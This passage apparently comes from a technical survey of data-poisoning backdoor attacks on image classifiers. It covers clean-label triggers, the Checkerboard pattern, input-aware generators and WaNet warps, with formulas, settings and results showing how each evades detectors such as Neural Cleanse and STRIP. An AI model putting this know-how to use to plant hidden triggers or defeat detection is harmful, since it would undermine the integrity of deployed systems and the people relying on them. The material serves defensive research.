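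The disadvantage of correct labels is clearer in the attacks' success rates. With 6,000 poisoned images, Liao and colleagues achieved an average success rate above 90%, using a trigger that changed no pixel by more than 10 levels, even at test time. SIG's wave was twice as strong in training and was then tripled at test time, and it reached 78–93% on the easiest classes. This comparison is also imperfect, because Liao and colleagues used a second model to design their trigger and attacked one source class at a time. Turner and colleagues' test is better evidence that correct labels make an attack less effective, because it kept the BadNets patch and changed only which images carried it.

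The share of the class with the trigger also matters to a reviewer, as it did with Chen and colleagues' faces, because one in five of the 50 km/h signs has the same faint strips.

Some of SIG's weakness comes from the wave itself. Guo, Tondi and Barni describe a comparison with Refool, a 2020 clean-label attack that adds simulated reflections, like those in a window. With 20% of the target class poisoned, Refool succeeded on 91% of images and SIG on 73%.

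### Deriving a better pattern

Barni and colleagues chose their signals by judgement and left the search for the best one to future work. In May 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues derived a pattern mathematically in *Checkerboard*. They reasoned that a trigger has to compete with the content of correctly labelled images, so it should change those images in a way that natural images rarely vary.

To measure this, they used the Fisher discriminant ratio. It takes the squared distance between the average clean image and the average triggered image, and divides it by the sum of the two groups' variances, along whichever direction separates the groups best. Let d be a pattern with values between −1 and 1, added at strength Δ. The ratio is then

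(Δ²/2) · dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to changes that are rare in natural images.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both, d = (1, 1), gives dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other, d = (1, −1), gives 2/0.1 = 20. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the second change stands out 19 times as much by this measure because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

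An attacker may have no images from which to estimate Σ. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a general assumption that horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels tend to have similar values. They also gave all three colour channels the same pattern. The quantity to maximise is then essentially the sum of (dᵢ − dⱼ)² over all pairs of adjacent pixels. Each pair contributes at most 4, when one value is 1 and the other is −1. The only patterns that reach this maximum for every pair are a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel and the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

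SIG's road-sign wave scores only about a thirteenth as much at the same strength, excluding the edges of the image. It always changes vertically neighbouring pixels by the same amount, and often changes horizontally neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. A ramp scores even lower, which helps to explain why it failed on road signs. On the plain background of a handwritten digit, though, even a slow ramp is unusual.

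Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.4% of the target class, and allowed each attack to change a pixel by at most 10 levels. At that same strength, the checkerboard succeeded on 95.72% of test images and SIG on 0.36%. With its published settings and 500 poisoned images, SIG reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10. The checkerboard reached 74.41% with a single poisoned image.

With larger photographs, keeping the labels correct again meant poisoning a large share of the target class. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of detailed photographs, the attack used images of 224 by 224 pixels and a strength of 16. It needed 520 poisoned images, 40% of the target class, to reach a success rate of 83.76%. With 460 images, the rate was 59.23%.

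Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation doesn't prove that a network will learn the checkerboard best, so they compared it with other patterns under the same CIFAR-10 conditions. The middle column below gives each pattern's score for differences between neighbours, relative to the checkerboard and ignoring the edges:

| Pattern | Relative score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, alternating every pixel | 1 | 95.72% |
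| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 1/2 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 1/2 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares | 1/2 | 33.93% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 1/2 | 4.15% |

The theory correctly predicted which pattern would work best, but it doesn't explain how the others ranked. Four patterns with about the same score had success rates from 4.15% to 84.01%. Regularity also seems to matter, since the random pattern did far worse than the others. This may be because the filters in a convolutional network quickly learn local patterns, as Liao and colleagues suggested in 2018 when they chose a repeating grid of altered pixels for one of their triggers.

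JPEG compression weakens the checkerboard trigger because it discards fine detail first. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's success rate fell to 44.77% at a JPEG quality of 95 and to 0.64% at 85. Yang and colleagues then tried the coarser checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares, with 100 poisoned images instead of 20. At a quality of 85, this version succeeded on 47.54% of images at the training strength and 98.44% at twice that strength. SIG's wave is coarser still and should survive compression better than the fine checkerboard, but a network needs many more poisoned images to learn it.

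## The input-aware generator: a different trigger for every image

The patch, cartoon, wave and checkerboard are all universal triggers. Detection software exploits this by reconstructing the pattern from the model or checking its effect on other pictures. In 2020, two research groups tried to remove this weakness by training a second neural network, called a generator, to produce many different triggers.

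### Triggers made from random numbers

The first method that Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* used no generator. For each poisoned image, they filled a small square with random pixel values and pasted it in one of four positions. The trained models gave the target label to 100% of triggered test images on three datasets. They had apparently learned to respond to a noisy square in certain places, whatever its pattern.

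Their second method, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), turns random numbers into a square pattern. The attacker trains this generator together with the classifier. In each round, the generator makes a batch of patterns and the attacker pastes them onto training images. The training program then measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label and uses that loss to adjust both networks, so the generator gradually produces patterns that the classifier can learn more easily. A third version, the conditional BaN, also takes the target label as an input, which lets the attacker choose a label at test time. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the conditional BaN reached 92% clean accuracy, against 92.4% for a clean model, and the attack success rate was close to 100%.

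BaN's generator never receives the image, so any of its patterns works on any image. A defender who finds one triggered image can cut out the square and paste it onto others. The loss also doesn't reward variety, and on MNIST the patterns looked very similar until Salem and colleagues added a dropout layer, which randomly sets some of the generator's outputs to zero.

Neural Cleanse classified all of Salem and colleagues' models as clean. They suggested two reasons: the triggers varied, and the models had a backdoor for every label. The second might be enough by itself, since Wang and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse fails when many labels are infected. STRIP was harder to evade. Even after Salem and colleagues halved the strength of the patterns, the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped for only some target labels. Grad-CAM's heat maps highlighted the square.

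### A generator that takes the image as input

Nguyen and Tran published their Input-Aware Dynamic attack in October 2020. Their generator g takes a clean image x and computes a pattern g(x) for that image. They set two conditions for any pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ:

diversity: ‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

non-reusability: f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ

The double bars denote the distance between two images or two patterns over all their pixels, and ε is a positive constant. B now has a second argument, the trigger to apply. The diversity condition requires different images to have noticeably different patterns. Non-reusability requires the classifier to still return the correct label yᵢ when image i carries a trigger made for image j.

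The generator is an encoder followed by a decoder. For a CIFAR-10 image, the encoder shrinks the 32-by-32 grid of pixels in three steps to a 4-by-4 grid with 128 numbers in each cell. The decoder expands this into a full-size colour pattern. Each cell of the small grid summarises a large part of the picture, so the pattern can depend on what the picture shows as well as on individual pixels.

A full-size pattern would cover the whole image, so a mask determines where it appears, using the same formula as the BadNets patch. The mask also varies with the image and comes from a separate generator, which Nguyen and Tran trained and froze before training the classifier and the pattern generator. TrojanVision, a software library with its own version of the attack, trains the mask generator for 25 passes through the data by default, with a density threshold of 0.032. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is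 equivalent to about 33 fully covered pixels out of 1,024. The altered pixels can be scattered across the image instead of grouped in a corner as in BadNets.

### One training step with two images

Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the training program has reached a picture of a car, x. It picks a second image at random, say a ship, x′. The generator computes a trigger for each, t = g(x) and t′ = g(x′). The program then draws a random number to select one of three training modes:

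| Mode | Probability | Image given to the classifier | Label to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10% | The car with its own trigger, B(x, t) | airplane |
| Cross-trigger | 10% | The car with the ship's trigger, B(x, t′) | car |
| Clean | 80% | The unaltered car, x | car |

The classification loss, L_cla, is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the label in the last column. The program adds a diversity loss to it:

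L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

L_total = L_cla + λ · L_div

This is the reciprocal of the ratio in the diversity condition, so it grows as the two patterns become more alike. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

If the draw selects attack mode and the classifier gives the triggered car a 0.6 probability of being an airplane, L_cla is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the two images are 10 units apart and their patterns are 5 units apart, L_div is 2 and the total is 2.51. If the patterns were only 1 unit apart, L_div would be 10.

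The program then adjusts both networks to lower the total. The classifier becomes more likely to label this triggered car "airplane". The generator's pattern for the car becomes easier to learn as a sign of that label and less like the ship's pattern. The next time the same car is used in training, the draw may select cross-trigger mode. The classifier is then trained to label the image "car" even though it contains a pattern from the same generator.

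To get both cases right, the classifier therefore has to learn to tell whether a strange pattern was made for the image underneath, not just detect the pattern.

### How well the triggers matched their images

Nguyen and Tran measured cross-trigger accuracy in addition to the usual clean accuracy and attack success rate. Cross-trigger accuracy is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly when each carries a trigger made for a different image.

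| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| German road signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

Neither network had processed these test images during training, so the generator could compute working triggers for new pictures. On CIFAR-10, a trigger made for one image still caused some mistakes on others, with cross-trigger accuracy 6.5 points below clean accuracy. The attack also worked on larger photographs. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), which compared several attacks, reported 99.60% success for this one on ten ImageNet classes, with clean accuracy of 97.80%, compared with 99.01% for a clean model.

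Nguyen and Tran then removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Without cross-trigger training, the CIFAR-10 model did as well as before on clean and triggered images, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%, which meant the generator's patterns had become reusable on any image. Varying the patterns was not enough to evade Neural Cleanse, which detected this model with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2.

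Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. Attack mode and cross-trigger mode then contradicted each other, because the classifier had to label the same triggered car both "airplane" and "car". All three percentages stayed at 10%, the level of random guessing. Nguyen and Tran blamed the contradiction, but four-fifths of the training examples are ordinary clean images, which it doesn't affect. The failure on clean images suggests that training the two networks together had also become unstable. When Nguyen and Tran removed cross-trigger training as well, the contradiction disappeared, leaving an ordinary BadNets-style backdoor.

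The attack didn't depend on a precise balance between the modes. Nguyen and Tran varied the probability of attack mode and of cross-trigger mode separately between 2.5% and 50%. More cross-trigger training raised cross-trigger accuracy from 80% to 93%. More attack training also raised it, which surprised them because attack mode never includes mismatched triggers. Training on more matching triggers may have helped the classifier recognise mismatched ones.

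### Tests against detection and repair

With the full training method, Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored models on any of the three datasets, because their anomaly indexes were below its threshold. It searches for one small patch that sends every image to the target label, but this backdoor doesn't need one. Other methods that reconstruct triggers have the same limitation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government programme that tested backdoor detectors, found that such methods performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, but warned that they assume a small, consistent trigger.

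Non-reusability, which Nguyen and Tran had trained for, also defeats STRIP. When STRIP overlays another picture on a triggered image, the content no longer matches the trigger, so the backdoor stops working. The classifier becomes uncertain, and the entropy of its predictions rises into the range of clean images.

Fine-Pruning couldn't separate the backdoor from the classifier's normal work either. Clean accuracy was never substantially higher than attack success at any stage of pruning. Mode Connectivity is a repair method that takes two tampered models, uses a small set of clean images to find a path of working models between them, and picks one from partway along. After this repair on CIFAR-10, the attack's failure rate on triggered images stayed within 20 points of the classifier's error rate on clean ones, even with 2,500 clean images.

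Grad-CAM's heat maps spread over the picture for the input-aware attack, but highlighted the trigger for BadNets and Salem and colleagues' attack. Nguyen and Tran attributed this to the network having to compare the trigger with the image, which makes both important to its answer. That fits the cross-trigger results, though the scattered mask may also have helped spread the heat maps.

These results apply to the defences available in 2020, most of which assumed a universal trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later found that defences based on a model's weights could easily weaken the stealthy attacks it tested.

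### Smoothing and compression

A defender might try to erase a trigger by processing every image before the classifier receives it. Nguyen and Tran smoothed the CIFAR-10 test images and, in a separate test, reduced the number of brightness levels in each colour channel. These are the results for a single target label:

| Processing | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% |
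| Smoothing, 3 by 3 pixels | 69.30% | 99.61% |
| Smoothing, 5 by 5 pixels | 35.24% | 99.67% |
| 8 levels per channel | 85.81% | 98.76% |
| 2 levels per channel | 22.87% | 89.94% |

Nguyen and Tran concluded that the attack was robust to this processing. However, a classifier that can no longer recognise blurred pictures may label many of them "airplane" with or without a trigger. With "airplane" as the target, each of those mistakes would count as a successful attack.

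The clean accuracies limit how much this could matter. A tenth of the test images show real airplanes. Even if the classifier recognised all of them after 3-by-3 smoothing, it must also have recognised at least 66% of the clean images from the other nine classes. Yet it labelled nearly all of those images "airplane" when they carried their triggers, so the triggers survived mild smoothing. After 5-by-5 smoothing, that minimum falls to 28%. Up to 72% of the non-airplanes might have been labelled "airplane" without any trigger, so the 99.67% is much weaker evidence that the triggers survived.

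In the all-to-all attack, by contrast, attack success fell along with clean accuracy when Nguyen and Tran smoothed the images. If blurring makes the network mistake a cat image containing the trigger for a dog, the network outputs the label that follows "dog" instead of the one that follows "cat", so the attack fails even if the trigger still works. The drop shows that the near-100% success depended on having a single target label, but it doesn't show that smoothing erased the trigger.

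Smoothing is a poor defence in any case, since even the mild version lowered clean accuracy by 25 points. JPEG compression was much more effective against the trigger. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.32% to 1.67% at JPEG quality 75 and 1.80% at quality 50. A working classifier would misclassify a similar share of clean images as the target class, so compression probably disabled the backdoor rather than just confusing the classifier.

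*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* also reported success rates of 71–82% after flipping, rotating, resizing or blurring the images. The attack was less robust in these tests than in Nguyen and Tran's own tests, and an attacker couldn't rely on it against a system that compresses images before classifying them.

### Would an adversarial example do the same job?

An adversarial example is an image with a small, computed change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer, even though nobody tampered with the classifier. The change usually differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran wrote that their triggers are hard to distinguish from such changes, and presented this as an advantage.

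The NeurIPS conference accepted Nguyen and Tran's paper, but one reviewer asked why an attacker would bother planting a backdoor if a fast method for making adversarial examples can also produce a different change for each image. The reviewer added that an attacker who controls the training has far more power and should achieve more with it, yet these triggers were very visible. Nguyen and Tran's reply didn't change the reviewer's mind.

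A backdoor has practical advantages over adversarial attacks. The attacker can train the classifier until the triggers work almost every time, and the generator computes each trigger in a single quick pass, whereas many adversarial attacks need a long search for every image. But the difference is partly one of degree. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found triggers with input-specific patterns and positions in a normally trained classifier. TrojanVision also has a setting that freezes the classifier and trains only the generators, so the attack produces adversarial examples.

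There is some evidence that an input-aware backdoor leaves a model less exposed to ordinary adversarial attacks than other backdoors do. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) made their own versions of four backdoor attacks and searched for small image changes that would produce the target label. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels, the search succeeded on 22.34% of images for the input-aware model and on at least 96.99% for the BadNets, blended and WaNet models. The input-aware figure rose to 93.63% when they raised the limit to 32 levels.

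Abad and colleagues' comparison may not apply to the original input-aware attack. They assumed that the attacker left the normal training procedure unchanged, whereas Nguyen and Tran's attacker trains the classifier and generator together. The input-aware trigger also succeeded on only 88.32% of images in Abad and colleagues' tests, compared with 99.32% in Nguyen and Tran's.

They also tested whether triggers other than the generator's could activate the backdoor. For each image, they searched for a change that both produced the target label and moved the model's internal features in the same average direction as the original triggers. Within the limit of 32 levels, this worked on 92.36% of the CIFAR-10 images. So an image can have other working triggers, even though its original trigger can't be reused on another image. This matters to defenders who try to remove the backdoor by retraining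 on known triggers. Abad and colleagues retrained the model on images with the original input-aware triggers and correct labels, but this didn't fully remove the backdoor.

### A visible trigger

People can see these triggers. Nguyen and Tran called the patterns "unnatural" in their conclusion and left the task of making them more realistic and less perceptible to future work. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* described them as clearly visible in its example images, and its similarity scores, discussed later, support this. The mask limits how much of the image changes, but nothing in the training loss makes the altered pixels resemble the ones they replace.

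Nguyen and Tran used "stealthy" to mean that the attack evaded software, especially software designed to detect a single trigger that works on every image. The attacker controls the training, so visibility matters only at test time, and the attack suits a system that automatically processes image files nobody looks at.

The input-aware generator is less suited to attacks through a camera, because it needs the image before it can compute the trigger. An attacker can't print one sticker in advance and put it on any road sign. Salem and colleagues pointed out that their square patterns can be printed and attached to an object, and that their generator can produce several triggers for the same image. They could also use a generator trained in advance to poison a dataset, without controlling the victim's training. Input-aware triggers have since spread to other digital systems, including vision-language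 models. *IAG* (Li, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses them to make these models locate the wrong object in a picture.

Salem and colleagues also made a fainter version of their own trigger. They enlarged the pattern to cover a whole CIFAR-10 image and blended it in at α = 0.1, which made it what they called "hardly visible". The attack still succeeded on 100% of images. The following year, in WaNet, Nguyen and Tran made a less visible trigger by replacing the generator with a single fixed warp. They kept a form of cross-trigger training, which they called noise mode.

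## WaNet: bending the image slightly

The triggers described so far all add something to an image. WaNet ("warping-based poisoned networks"), by Nguyen and Tran, instead warps the image itself. It shifts each part by a fraction of a pixel, in directions that vary smoothly across the picture, so a straight edge bends very slightly. They argued that people, though good at spotting things that don't belong in a picture, are bad at noticing small changes of shape, which networks detect easily.

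WaNet has no generator network, unlike the input-aware attack the same two researchers published the year before. The attacker draws one random warping field before training and applies it to every image. Doan (2021), in *LIRA*, called such warps "manually designed" because they come from a fixed recipe rather than a trained network. The field is a universal trigger, and only the residual differs between images, because the effect of moving pixels depends on what they show.

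Nguyen and Tran chose an elastic warp, which smoothly stretches some areas of the image and squeezes others. Rotating or tilting the whole image would be a poor trigger because photographs of the same scene from different angles already differ in that way, so an ordinary photograph could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Drawing the field

The warping field M gives every pixel of the triggered image a horizontal and a vertical offset. The offsets say where in the clean image to look up that pixel's value. The recipe is

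M = clip(upsample(s · R / mean|R|))

R is a k-by-k grid of control points spread evenly over the image, each with two random numbers between −1 and 1. With k = 4, the grid has 16 control points, so 32 random numbers determine the trigger. Dividing R by its mean absolute value makes the average magnitude of the numbers 1, and s then sets the strength.

Suppose the grid contains only the random numbers 0.1, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.7. Dividing them by their mean absolute value, 0.4, gives 0.25, −1.25, 0.75 and −1.75. Multiplying by s = 0.5 then gives 0.125, −0.625, 0.375 and −0.875.

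Upsampling fills in offsets for the pixels between the control points. It uses bicubic interpolation, which draws smooth curves through the known values, so neighbouring pixels move by nearly the same amount. Clipping then keeps every lookup position inside the image, since the warp could otherwise leave a suspicious black or blank margin.

The formula doesn't give the unit of s, but the training code does. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) has its own version of the WaNet training script, which divides the scaled offsets by the image height in pixels and adds them to coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image. On a 32-pixel image, s = 0.5 therefore gives an average offset of 0.5/32, about 0.016, at the control points. Adjacent pixels are 2/31, about 0.065, apart on that scale, so the average shift is about a quarter of a pixel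 along each axis. The largest shifts are about half a pixel.

The four numbers in the example would become shifts of roughly 0.06, −0.31, 0.19 and −0.44 pixels. The same s shifts large and small images by about the same number of pixels, because the offset and the distance between pixels both shrink as the image gets larger. The shift is therefore a much smaller fraction of a large image's width than of a small one's.

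### Why the change gathers at edges

A lookup position usually falls between pixels, so WaNet uses bilinear sampling, which averages the four nearest pixels and gives closer ones more weight. For a purely horizontal shift, only two pixels matter. A position halfway between pixels with values of 100 and 180 gets a value of 140, while a position between two pixels of 100 gets 100.

This is the result of looking up every pixel in a short row half a pixel to its right:

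| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Warped image | 100 | 100 | 140 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | +40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping keeps pixel 6 at 180 because there is no pixel to its right. Flat areas don't change, so the whole residual falls on the edge between 100 and 180. If the row went from 180 down to 100 instead, pixel 3 would change by −40. The same field can therefore brighten a spot in one image and darken that spot in another.

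A slight warp can change individual pixels a lot. At a border between pure black and pure white, a quarter-pixel shift changes a pixel by about 64 brightness levels, whereas Chen and colleagues' blended trigger, at a ratio of 0.2, changed no pixel by more than 51. The warp is still harder to see than a blended cartoon, probably because it only moves edges already in the picture, while the cartoon adds new ones. The largest change to any pixel is therefore a poor measure of how visible a trigger is.

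Nguyen and Tran judged from their own example images that the warp was almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75. In their inspection test, covered later, people sorted 28% of the images wrongly.

### The noise mode

Nguyen and Tran first trained WaNet like BadNets, by warping some of the training images and giving them the target label. The models had high clean accuracy and attack success, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned "pixel-wise artifacts" instead of the warp.

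The patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed support this. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, the smallest pattern that made the model classify every image as an airplane was large and shaped roughly like an airplane. For the backdoored model, a few scattered dots were enough. The same thing happened on handwritten digits and German road signs, and with a different target label.

Nguyen and Tran don't say what the artefacts were, but one candidate is blur. Bilinear sampling averages neighbouring pixels, which softens fine detail. With a fixed warping field, this softening is the same at each location in every triggered image. A network could learn that pattern of blur without learning which way the pixels had moved.

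Their remedy was a third kind of training example, which they called noise mode. For each training image x with true label y, the program picks one of three options:

- with probability 70%, it leaves the image as it is, with label y;
- with probability 10%, it warps the image with the field M and changes the label to the target;
- with probability 20%, it warps the image with M plus random noise and keeps the label y.

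The noise gives every pixel its own extra offset. Wang, Mei and colleagues' script draws each offset uniformly from about −0.5 to 0.5 pixels, so the noise is about as large as the field M, but it changes abruptly from pixel to pixel while M changes smoothly. Both warps average neighbouring pixels in the same way, so the network can no longer use blur alone to choose the label. Like the cross-trigger examples in the input-aware attack, these images train the classifier to ignore changes that only resemble the trigger.

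With noise mode, the patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed were about as dense as those from clean models, and it no longer flagged the backdoor. Clean accuracy and attack success were similar with and without noise mode. It hides the backdoor from detection software but doesn't change how the trigger looks to people.

### How well it worked

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5 throughout, with the probabilities listed above. Other researchers still copy these settings when they use WaNet for comparison. For example, Pang (2026) kept the 10% and 20% probabilities in *Long Tailed Backdoor Attack*.

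The table gives results for the all-to-one attack and, in the last three columns, the all-to-all attack. Noise accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly after the noisy field warps them. The face dataset, CelebA, has eight classes, one for each combination of three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, mouth open and smiling).

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Noise accuracy | All-to-all: clean | All-to-all: attack | All-to-all: noise |
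|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 99.44% | 95.90% | 94.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
| German road signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.73% | 78.58% | 76.12% |

In the results that Nguyen and Tran published with their code, the attack success rate on the road signs is 99.33%, slightly higher than in the paper.

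The all-to-all success rate for faces was low, at 78.58%, because it can hardly exceed clean accuracy, which was 78.73%. Success fell furthest below clean accuracy on MNIST, by about 3.5 points.

The choice of random field had little effect on the attack. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different field, and attack success averaged 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The strength of the warp had a larger effect. When k or s was small, attack success fell while clean accuracy stayed the same. They suggested that the warped images then looked so much like clean ones that the network treated them as a minority of wrongly labelled examples. As k or s increased, success rose and levelled off near 100%.

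The noise accuracy clearly shows that the model ignores a rough version of its own trigger, but not how it would respond to a different smooth warp. In Wang, Mei and colleagues' version of the script, the noise test uses the same kind of jittered field as the training, so a network that responded to any smooth quarter-pixel warp could also score well.

### Photographing a screen

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether the trigger would still work after being photographed. They displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 48 of the 50 triggered ones (96%). The trigger evidently survived, though with so few images the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

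If a 32-pixel-wide image fills 640 pixels of a screen, a shift of a quarter of a pixel becomes five screen pixels, which a phone camera can easily record. The researchers had also randomly cropped and rotated the training images, which probably made the model tolerant of slightly misaligned photographs.

They presented the result as evidence of a practical physical attack. It is practical against a system that photographs screens or printed pictures, such as a face scanner that accepts a photo held up to the camera, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to add the trigger to a real object. An attacker can stick a Post-it on any stop sign as a trigger, but a warp has to bend everything in the frame, so the attacker would need to replace the sign with a warped copy. Even then, the background would stay unwarped, and the sign would have to appear at about the right size and position for its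 warp to match the trigger.

### Why tests built for patches miss it

The backdoored models passed all four standard tests in both the all-to-one and all-to-all versions of the attack.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a fixed pattern, but a warp changes pixel values differently in each image. In the row of six pixels above, the same shift raised pixel 3 by 40 levels in one image and lowered it by 40 in another, so no single pattern can reproduce it. Neural Cleanse can still find a pattern that forces the label, but that pattern has to be about as large as the one it finds for a clean model. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, WaNet's anomaly index was lower than the clean model's.

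A single Neural Cleanse index is weak evidence, though. Nguyen and Tran warned in the notes to their code that the method is unstable and that its index may vary between runs.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, provided stronger evidence by using Neural Cleanse to repair models as well as to detect backdoors. The defender reconstructs the trigger, then retrains the model to ignore it. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before and after the repair:

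| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 2.33% |
| Blended cartoon, α = 0.1 | 98.25% | 5.70% |
| WaNet | 98.64% | 98.52% |

The repair worked against the cartoon trigger even though the cartoon covers the whole image, so spreading the trigger out was not enough to defeat the repair. Unlike the warp, the cartoon moves each pixel towards the same value in every image, and a mask and a pattern can reproduce that change.

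Wang, Mei and colleagues drew the same conclusion about other defences that search for a static pattern in the pixels. They proposed searching the model's internal features for a common effect instead.

STRIP fails to detect WaNet because the clean pictures it overlays aren't warped. Their edges break up the consistent displacement that the classifier learned, so the entropy stays in the normal range. The Grad-CAM heat maps looked like those of a clean model, as expected for a change that covers the whole picture.

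Fine-Pruning didn't help either, since clean accuracy was never much higher than attack success, no matter how many neurons the researchers removed. They didn't explain why. Perhaps the same neurons detect both displaced and ordinary edges, so they are active on clean images too.

Nguyen and Tran also tested spectral signatures, a defence for people who hold the training data. It takes the model's internal features for each training image, finds the direction in which they vary most, and discards images that lie unusually far along it. With 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 images, the two groups overlapped completely.

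Nguyen and Tran wrote in their conclusion that WaNet passed "all the known defense methods". The four standard tests are mostly designed to detect patches, so the results mainly confirm that a warp isn't a patch. Researchers later took measurements inside the model, covered below, without assuming that the trigger was a patch.

### What the attacker has to control

Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker has "total control over the training process" and delivers a finished model. This let them exclude defences that clean the data or change the training. But Huang and colleagues noticed that WaNet changes only the images and labels, while the loss, training schedule and network are standard. An attacker could therefore, in principle, prepare the warped images in advance and hand over a dataset rather than a finished model.

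Noise mode requires the attacker to alter more images, because each triggered image needs two others with the jittered warp and the correct label. With the original probabilities, a set of 50,000 would contain 5,000 triggered images and 10,000 noise images, or 30% of the data. Only the triggered images are mislabeled, so someone who checks labels can find them no matter how slight the warp is.

An attacker who runs the training can also vary the triggered images and the noise. *attack.Wanet*, the implementation in BackdoorBench, a software library for comparing backdoor attacks, warps images while the model trains and sets the poisoned share for each batch. If a new random tenth of the images carries the trigger on each pass through the data, an image has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of never carrying it in 100 passes. The noise is also new each time, whereas a dataset prepared in advance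 has one fixed set of triggered images and one fixed sample of noise.

This hardly mattered on small images. Huang and colleagues put the trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, kept the original k, s and noise rate, and trained a network normally. The attack succeeded on 98.64% of images, and clean accuracy was 94.29%.

On larger photographs, the original settings failed. Huang and colleagues used 30 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels, again with 5% of the images triggered. Even after they doubled the strength to s = 1 and dropped noise mode, they needed a much finer control grid:

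| Grid size k | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.31% | 6.87% |
| 32 | 77.64% | 14.98% |
| 128 | 81.29% | 91.69% |
| 224 | 80.98% | 96.22% |

If their version scaled the offsets as the script above does, s = 1 shifts pixels by half a pixel on average. Edges in a large photograph usually spread over several pixels, so a half-pixel shift changes the brightness much less than in a 32-pixel image. With k = 4, the control points are about 74 pixels apart, and the pixels between them move almost together.

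The setting that worked best, k = 224, is a different kind of trigger because it gives every pixel its own random offset. With nothing left to interpolate, the field roughens edges instead of bending the picture smoothly. Nguyen and Tran had required a smooth field so that the images would look natural, so their claim of invisibility doesn't automatically carry over to this version.

Huang and colleagues also tested a defence that shrinks each image by a tenth before classifying it, and the results fit this reading. Attack success fell only to 85.59% with the smooth warp on CIFAR-10, but to 3.58% with the rough warp on ImageNet. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which would erase a random jitter much more thoroughly than a gradual bend. The defence also lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 20 points in both cases.

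Noise mode also stopped being useful on the large photographs, where adding it back cut attack success from 96.22% to 31.72%. A likely reason is that the trigger was now a jitter itself, so adding more jitter produced correctly labeled images that looked very similar to the triggered ones, and the network had trouble telling them apart.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, also tested an attacker who supplies only data, and got less consistent results. Their networks received a number and an image of a handwritten digit, and had to output the sum. With 10% of the training set poisoned, a BadNets patch succeeded more than 99% of the time. WaNet, with k = 6 and s = 0.5, averaged 84% to 87% for three target answers, with standard deviations of 13 to 21 percentage points over five runs.

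In preliminary runs with the original k = 4 and s = 0.5, the averages were only 72% to 79%. Doubling s raised them to between 94% and 97%, so the weak results came at least partly from a trigger too faint for these networks to learn reliably. The networks also trained for only five passes through the data, which may not have been enough. When the task was multiplication instead of addition, though, WaNet had a higher average than the patch for three of five target answers, because the patch's results varied even more between runs.

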